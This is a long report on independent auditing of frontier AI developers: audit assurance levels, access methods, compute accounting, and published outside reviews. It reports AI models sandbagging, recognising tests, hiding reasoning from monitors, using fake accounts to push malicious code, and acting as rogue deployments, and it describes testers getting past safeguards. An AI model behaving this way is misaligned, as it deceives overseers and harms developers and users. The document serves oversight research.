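An AAL-1 auditor examines one system, using private sets of test questions and a limited number of attacks on the safeguards. This can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests, a filter that clearly fails, or an obvious mismatch between a company's policy and its paperwork. But the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and so would miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a rule that staff ignore in practice, or anything the company deliberately hid. The auditor might honestly conclude that "within our three-week evaluation using API access" they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Some professions wouldn't call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include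 it because it is better than self-assessment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They also read release checklists and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. If Heron's developer had run its laboratory test in five ways and published only the lowest score, an AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of finding out. The auditor could conclude that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule for this deployment. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying, so it would probably miss a secret training run or a carefully maintained fraud.

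Auditors need several methods because each misses something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that rerunning a test can expose a mistake in how the company carried it out. A review of the test's design won't expose that mistake, but it can show that a test for weapon-making ability actually measures general knowledge of microbiology. An auditor who reads the company's whole safety argument can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but the safeguards may not work in practice as the documents describe.

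An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. Auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as staff make them and use automated monitoring to detect changes in models and in the use of computing power. They could say that they have "continuous visibility into all major training runs" and that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Such an audit would catch most concealment, but not by a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment. It also depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on it in a very high-stakes situation.

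AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume that the other side is trying to deceive them. It might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and attack their own verification system to find its weaknesses. They could then confirm that a developer had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The remaining gaps would be evasion techniques nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

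Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean any company that, within the past year, has produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

### What the estimates leave out

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures, which may be too low for investigations that involve a lot of data. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent about $400,000 on AI analysis alone during six days at OpenAI in the summer. That is within the range for an entire AAL-1 audit. But the two groups were investigating the attack on Hugging Face and had about 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so few routine audits would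 need to spend as much.

Large developers can afford any of these audits. Even $5 million a year would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. Qualified auditors are probably harder to find than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

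The levels also combine several things that can vary separately. An auditor might spend three weeks with deep access to one system, or two years with shallow access to everything, and neither fits neatly into a column of the table. Buck, of Redwood Research, thinks Brundage and colleagues conflate generating facts, for example by trying to break into a server, with analysing what a body of facts implies about risk. These take different skills, and he doubts that one organisation should do both. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists, which answers part of his complaint. It would still help if auditors reported which facts they had established themselves and which they had accepted from the company.

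### How the forecasts have turned out

AAL-2 appears to be late. Brundage and colleagues expected it to be ready by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. In September, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. By December, no published audit seems to have met the full description of AAL-2.

But outsiders have now worked as embedded evaluators, an arrangement that was only a suggestion in January. Embedded evaluators have access like an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe two such assessments in 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, and METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI. These assessments went deeper than AAL-1 in places, but they were short and covered a narrow part of each company's work. At OpenAI, the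 evaluators could not query the model involved in the incident.

AAL-3 requires auditors to remain at the company. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This progress was faster than might have been expected, but an employee's access is much less than the authority to examine anything in the company. AAL-3 also requires a reliable account of all major computing, and is unlikely to be ready in early 2027. The forecast was not necessarily a bad one, because it depended on significant investment starting soon after January.

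### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything in the report and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. All involve treating one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as enough to judge the whole.

The most obvious problem is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, a perfect audit of Anthropic's public models in August would have missed Model 2, which was the company's most capable model at the time but was only used internally.

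Configuration drift happens when a company changes its settings after the audit. Suppose Heron's filter blocks any request it rates at least 20% likely to be dangerous. In April, a month after the audit, customers complain that it blocks harmless questions, and an engineer raises the threshold to 40%. The weights are the same, but the auditor's results on the filter no longer apply. Auditors can reduce this problem by stating which settings a conclusion depends on and withdrawing the conclusion when those settings change. Brundage and colleagues propose checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically.

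Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. Heron might refuse to plan the production of a toxin but answer 30 innocent-looking questions about equipment, temperatures and suppliers. A program could then ask those questions and assemble the answers into the plan. An auditor who tests only the model will miss this risk. The same auditor will overestimate the risk of a system whose model has alarming abilities but whose strong controls leave little danger.

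The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with strict logins, usage limits and monitoring, while the server that stores the weights has an old password shared by 40 researchers. If a thief copied Heron's weights, the audit of its filters would be irrelevant. Thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. If a company hires a separate firm to test its security, the lead auditor should therefore see that firm's findings.

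An AAL-1 audit is too short to avoid all four errors, but the auditor needs almost no time to list in the report which systems, settings and buildings they did not examine.

### Giving access without leaks

Having auditors work remotely to prevent leaks can make leaks more likely, because remote auditors need login details that work over the internet, which hackers can steal. An auditor who reads the same files in a locked room, on a computer the company owns, creates much less risk.

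Charnock and colleagues collect several of the many precedents for on-site reading. In American patent cases, experts may inspect a company's source code on a secured computer in its lawyers' offices. Nobody may take copies away, and staff log every inspection. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable room, and the inspectors get read-only access to relevant systems. An AI developer could make similar arrangements and have its lawyers check an auditor's notes before the auditor leaves. The company would then learn what the auditor had found interesting, so it may be better for a neutral third party to hold the notes.

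Being on site gives auditors access to people, which Chiodo thinks they need most. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, worry that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. This drawback is serious, but it seems worth accepting for most questions about internal practice, because an outsider who can't ask staff which documents matter is unlikely to find problems.

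Clean rooms come from mergers, where two competitors may need to compare confidential information before they are allowed to combine. A small team examines the information in an isolated room or computer system, from which nothing can leave without permission, and stays out of business decisions that the information could influence. In an AI audit, one vetted team might read Heron's training methods while another studied its security, and neither would know enough to copy the model. Dividing the work this way makes abstraction errors more likely, so at least one person needs to know enough about each part to see how they fit together.

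An auditor can test a model without getting its weights by using a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model to answer them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips. The trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use, and Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that the method needed to become much more efficient before it could handle frontier models.

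Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. Charnock and colleagues would also have evaluators say whether each redaction matters to the conclusions. Anthropic has promised not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable, but Edwards expects the choice of redactions to be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent arbitration, which would help with this.

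Some summaries require much more trust than others. If an auditor writes that Heron's filters stopped 97 of 100 attacks, readers have to trust that the auditor is reporting honestly. If the auditor writes only "based on private facts, things look ok", they also have to trust the auditor's judgement about what counts as OK. Buck calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an insult and thinks the practice is sometimes useful. Auditors should publish the underlying facts whenever they safely can, so that other experts can disagree with the conclusion.

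### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A company could give its auditor a more cautious version of Heron than the one it sells. This could also happen by accident, for instance if engineers update the public version during the audit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even getting a near-identical version for repeat tests is often difficult.

One approach, which belongs to AAL-2, is to compare statistical signatures. The auditor asks both versions the same questions many times and compares how often each gives a particular answer. Models usually have an element of randomness, so the auditor needs enough repetitions to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the audited version answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time and the public version 60% of the time. If the auditor asks each version n times, the standard error of the difference between them is:

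> √(0.7 × 0.3 / n + 0.6 × 0.4 / n) = √(0.45 / n)

With 100 repetitions, this is 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is 2.1 points, and a gap of 10 would be very strong evidence that the versions differ. The auditor should test the public version through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company can't recognise the questions and redirect them to the audited version.

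A difference in the answers shows that something has changed, but not what. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the two versions might differ only on questions the auditor never asked. In January, researchers did not yet understand the limits of these signatures well, even for detecting changes to the weights. They had done little work on whether signatures could reveal changes to filters or to the standing instructions a company gives its model.

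A cryptographic fingerprint is more precise. A program turns the file containing Heron's weights into a short code, and changing a single weight would produce a different code. The auditor can record the code during the audit and ask for it again later. But a matching code proves only that the company still has the same file. To learn whether its servers are running that file, the auditor needs evidence from the hardware.

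### How auditors could find undisclosed training

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it is difficult to hide from someone with complete records. In compute accounting, an auditor lists the company's chips, works out how much computing they could have done and compares this with what the company says they did.

Suppose Heron's developer has 100,000 chips, which together provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its logs assign 200 million to particular training runs, experiments and customers, or to idle time and repairs. That leaves 16 million, or about 7%. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing time would be enough for:

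> 16,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than twice the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only about a quarter of California's. An auditor could therefore rule out a hidden training run above California's threshold in this period, but not one above the European threshold. That conclusion would be wrong if the company had left chips off the list or recorded a secret training run as customer use.

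Missing computing hours may only reflect incomplete records. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing. The hours could also have been used by an AI agent that obtained computing power without permission, which the company would presumably want to know about. Some dangerous acts, such as carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, take almost no computing.

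Hardware attestation could make the records harder to fake. A chip produces a statement of its identity, configuration and state, signed with a secret key that the company can't read. If every chip had to report regularly, an auditor would notice one that stopped reporting or ran unapproved software. The company could still buy chips in secret or tamper with the keys, so AAL-4 includes surprise inspections and dismantling sample chips.

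Other methods would check the training itself. "Proof of training" techniques are meant to show that the declared data and computing produced a given model. With zero-knowledge proofs, a company could prove a statement about its model, such as how much computing went into it, without revealing anything else. An auditor could also install a data diode, a device that lets a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre but no commands in.

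| Method | What it could tell an auditor | State in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading and clean rooms | What internal records contain | Routine in other industries |
| Secure enclaves | How a model performs, without either side revealing its secrets | Trials on small systems |
| Statistical signatures | Whether the tested and deployed models differ | Emerging, with poorly understood limits |
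| Compute accounting | Whether a large amount of computing is unexplained | Technically difficult; auditors at lower levels mostly rely on the company's figures |
| Attestation across all hardware | Whether chips are running only approved work | Not yet feasible at the scale AAL-4 requires |
| Proof of training and zero-knowledge proofs | Whether specific claims about a model are true | Research; too inefficient for frontier models |

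An auditor trying to find a secret training run in 2026 would depend mostly on people, documents and incomplete logs. These sources can still be useful, because a large training run involves many employees, any of whom might disclose it.

### When a company refuses access

Every method above fails if the company refuses the access it needs. Refusal is sometimes right, for example if an auditor asks for customers' private conversations that have nothing to do with the audit. Charnock and colleagues propose that a company should grant evaluators' requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it should tell them the reason.

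If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105, but these are slightly milder. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need usually either qualify their opinion, saying the accounts are sound except for the part they couldn't check, or decline to give one. They don't conclude that the accounts are false. Investors can still draw that inference themselves, so companies try hard to avoid both outcomes.

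A refusal is stronger evidence of danger when companies with safe models rarely refuse. The reader who gives Heron a 10% chance of being dangerous might assume that a company with a dangerous model would refuse a certain request 80% of the time, while a company with a safe one would refuse it 20% of the time because of real worries about leaks. A refusal would then raise the reader's estimate to 31%. If the auditor offered to read the material in a locked room, and only 5% of companies with safe models would refuse that while the 80% figure stayed the same, a refusal would raise the estimate to 64%. Secure access therefore has a second benefit, because it makes it harder for companies to use the risk of leaks, their best excuse, to justify a refusal.

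Auditors can also be too harsh. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which initially rated Google poorly for security because the company disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind staff, who had information the project lacked, found the project less credible as a result. But if auditors give their best guess instead, any company doing worse than people expect has a reason to keep quiet. A sensible compromise is to report what the company refused to show separately from the verdict. An auditor might write, "We found no breach in the records we saw. The company refused to show us its server logs for May and rejected our offer to read them on its premises." Staff who know that the May logs are harmless would have no reason to dismiss this, and everyone else would know to ask the company about them.

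### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence at the lower levels comes from auditors' tests of a model, and it is weaker if the model's behaviour depends on who appears to be asking. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to reason longer and more critically, and answer more cautiously, when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

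Models can also learn to recognise tests during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, which found that o3 mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20% by the end. They warn that a finished model may show no trace of behaviour that was visible halfway through training. This is a good reason to give auditors saved copies of the model from different points in training, not only the release version.

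Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. An auditor could do this with records of real use, as long as the company protected its customers' privacy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use can't reveal a problem before it happens. He is right, since nobody should wait for a real attempt to make a weapon to learn how Heron responds. Auditors need evidence from both real use and tests, and they should be more suspicious if the two disagree.

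This problem affects even the highest assurance levels, whose designers were mainly concerned with deception by companies. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months from being able to plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. White-box access may help by letting auditors study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But even if an honest company gave its auditor every file it had, the auditor might still not know whether Heron was behaving normally. Steinhardt told Krywko that, as a field, "we don't really know how to solve it".

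## What outside reviews have found so far

Outsiders with non-public access have been reviewing frontier developers' models, safeguards and risk reports since at least 2024. Those who reviewed risk reports usually agreed that the risk was low, but often thought the evidence was weaker than the company did. METR has written most of the published reviews of risk reports, while the British and American governments' AI institutes have mainly tested models and their safeguards.

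### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July 2026. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on this risk for METR and considered whether the evidence supported the rating.

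Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It thinks they are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

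The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not use its veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They published their review on 20 October, more than two months after the risk report came out.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

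The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one covertly, is misaligned enough to try, and gets past the safeguards. A reader might put the chances of these at 1%, 20% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it:

> 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1%

If the next model raises the first figure to 50%, the total becomes 5%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. A company that relies mainly on its models' limits therefore needs to reassess the risk with every significant improvement, including those to unreleased models.

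The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review, but the cuts to its own report had made the monitoring look better, which readers would not have known without a reviewer who had seen both versions.

Anthropic lists similar weaknesses in its own report. It says that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR and Anthropic seem to disagree more about how much confidence is left after accounting for these problems than about which problems exist.

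Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any change in response to the review. But five days before the review came out, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the new terms but can still require redactions within categories set in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to do their review before this announcement, did not have that access.

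### The 2025 review of the sabotage report

A year earlier, METR had more contact with Anthropic's staff and more influence on the result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The claim covered nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or leaving hidden flaws in code.

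The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critique by another Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. METR asked further questions in writing and on calls. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the review depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability.

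METR then got permission to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers, which is mildly reassuring, though the sample was a single volunteer.

The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

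Anthropic revised parts of its report as a result. It also addressed many of METR's other criticisms, and METR's list of significant issues shrank from six in an earlier draft to three in the published version. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to it.

METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of misaligned reasoning by "instinct", without writing any of it down. Anthropic's alignment tests might then miss it, especially if the model could tell it was being tested. METR thought this was unlikely, and not much of a danger in a model as limited as Opus 4, which often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

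METR had already found in 2025 that Anthropic was overconfident about its alignment evidence, but this was tolerable because the model's capabilities were limited. Although the models in the August 2026 report were far more capable, METR was still relying on limits to their capabilities.

Seeing the withheld evidence supported METR's agreement with Anthropic in 2025, but in 2026 the withheld examples made METR more doubtful. METR thought the 2025 redactions were reasonable, and only two of them affected its view of Anthropic's claims. They covered how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not verify the compute estimates.

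The timing also differed. In 2025 METR saw drafts and published on the same day as Anthropic, so Anthropic could correct its report before anyone relied on it. For 67 days, readers of the August 2026 report had only the company's account of its misalignment risk.

### METR's other reviews in 2026

Anthropic also revised reports after METR's reviews in early 2026. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the main disagreement was again over the alignment assessment. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a new draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and it expected the public report to change accordingly.

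METR was harsher about the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which used non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism concerns the argument, and the risk might still have been very low.

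By November METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive other data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so a company that correctly judges the current risk to be low can still be late to act.

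METR published this review alongside its heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. This is a sensible way to handle heavy redaction, because readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

METR's tests of individual models have become less informative on their own. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. With the help of a small amount of information from Anthropic, it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

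METR's (2026) assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. An outside test that depends mostly on the company's own figures is much closer to a review of its paperwork, so it is more important that somebody checks those figures.

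Nearly all of this work concerns one company. The main exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. METR (2026) collected incidents and rated them by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how deceptive it had been. Few companies would volunteer such a collection about themselves, and a comparison across four companies is even harder to get without an outsider.

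### Tests by the British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) often test models before release, under agreements with the developers. In November 2024 they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before its release, they had tested the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The testers routinely got past the safeguards they tried. They wrote the report themselves, but it is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

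The effects of their work in 2025 are easier to trace. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and CAISI later attacked the released product. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two security flaws that could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first believed other protections made the flaws useless, but CAISI combined the flaws with an attack on the model and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

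AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over several months. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models without them. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, policy enforcement and filters. Anthropic gave both institutes similar access and said that one of their discoveries led it to restructure its safeguards.

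The public mostly knows about this work from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. The companies had good reasons to keep the attacks secret until they fixed the weaknesses involved. But they chose which successes to describe, and nobody outside can tell how many of the reported weaknesses were left unfixed.

More recently, AISI has published findings awkward for developers. During one of its tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both AISI and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. Someone who read only Anthropic's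 account might not have known about this disagreement.

Testing models from several developers also lets an institute notice trends. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. This matters for preparedness because developers usually monitor a model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning.

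### Rivals and outside experts in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment. Each gave the other access through its ordinary interface with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

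A rival developer has the skills to run such tests and an obvious reason to look for faults, but it also has a reason to go easy, since its own models will be tested in return. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the results were unflattering to both in some respects. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released by then, was better in several of the areas tested, but it did not attribute the improvement to Anthropic's findings. Neither company saw the other's training records or decisions about release, so the exercise tested their models and not their broader preparedness.

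OpenAI also sought outside advice before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can download open weights and retrain them, and the company can't take them back. OpenAI therefore trained a dangerous version itself to estimate what an attacker could achieve in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that this version did not reach the High threshold in the company's framework.

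METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They read a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as most urgent. OpenAI added a test of fixing laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried stronger ways of drawing out the model's abilities.

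OpenAI adopted nine of the reviewers' urgent recommendations but not the other three, which are at least as interesting. OpenAI published both numbers itself, which is good practice because a company that mentions only the advice it took can make any review look successful. But the reviewers didn't repeat the experiment, so they could judge whether the method was sound, but not whether OpenAI had carried it out correctly.

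### How much the reviews changed

| Review | Changed a document | Changed a test or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Yes | Not clear |
| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Yes, a revised draft | None known |
| METR, automated research, February 2026 report | Yes, a revision expected | None known |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment, August 2026 report | None known | None known |
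| METR, automated research, August 2026 report | None known | None known |
| CAISI and AISI, OpenAI's safeguards | Not the aim | Yes |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's safeguards | Not the aim | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's models | Not the aim | Not clear |
| Outside experts, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes, to the tests |

Companies have changed their practices most clearly when a reviewer found a specific flaw that engineers could fix. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two outsiders with deep access found gaps in the company's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later widened its coverage. When a reviewer instead says that an argument is too weak, the company can rewrite it but may not know how to get better evidence. The last two reviews of Anthropic's reports are also recent, so some changes may still come.

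Several of the most valuable discoveries were things the company did not know. Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about its training in 2025, apparently because it had not looked closely enough, and OpenAI's engineers had misjudged how dangerous two flaws were. Anthropic noticed the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. Much of the benefit of a review may come from having to assemble evidence for someone who will ask questions about it. A company could get some of this from a demanding internal review.

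These cases are not a fair sample of the industry. Most involve Anthropic or OpenAI, which had the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Companies that expect bad results can decline to take part, and those in METR's four-company pilot could withdraw without METR saying so. There is also no public list of reviews that companies commissioned but never released. The published record therefore probably makes developers look better prepared and more responsive to criticism than they are on average.

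The questions that a developer and reviewer agree on similarly limit what a review can find. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to detect dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports that year covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so even an excellent reviewer would have had no particular reason to find it.

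None of these reviews concluded that a company's catastrophic risk was high. It was fairly easy for Anthropic to publish criticism from a reviewer who accepted its main conclusion. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do with a review that rejected its main conclusion, particularly if the review arrived a week before a major release and the developer could still veto publication.

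## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Developers could have refused any of these reviews, so they have had a large say in who examines them and on what terms. If audits become routine and developers keep this power, they will be able to reward lenient auditors and drop strict ones.

### How paying clients get lenient audits

Suppose Heron's developer asks two firms to bid for an audit. The first wants a year, a version of the model without filters, and the right to publish its findings. The second offers to spend three weeks with the public version and let the developer approve the report. The developer can get a weaker audit without bribing anyone, by hiring the second firm, and the first will learn to ask for less in its next bid.

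After winning a contract, an auditor has to think about the next one. An auditor who cared only about money would shade a report whenever:

> future profit from the client > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

If Heron's developer is worth $2 million in future profit to the auditor, and a misleading report has a 5% chance of costing the auditor $10 million, the expected cost of misleading the public is $500,000. The auditor would be better off financially issuing the misleading report than losing the developer as a client.

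AI evaluators may worry more about access than fees. Brundage and colleagues note that access to future models depends on staying on good terms with the developer, which gives even a non-profit a reason to soften its conclusions. A narrow contract can weaken an audit in a similar way even if the evaluator is honest. Developers usually negotiate these contracts individually and in confidence, so readers may never learn what a company kept out of scope. Moving between jobs at evaluators and developers can also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be agreeable, and one who used to work there may still own shares in it.

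Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, faced several of these pressures. Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put $52 million at risk. Andersen was also auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. An AI evaluator that helped write a developer's safety framework and later audited the company against it would also be reviewing its own work.

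### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit from a certified auditor, whom they chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all.

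The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
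- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that were under the usual system, without telling the auditors beforehand that this might happen. In the table, "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Usual system | New system |
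|---|---|---|
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

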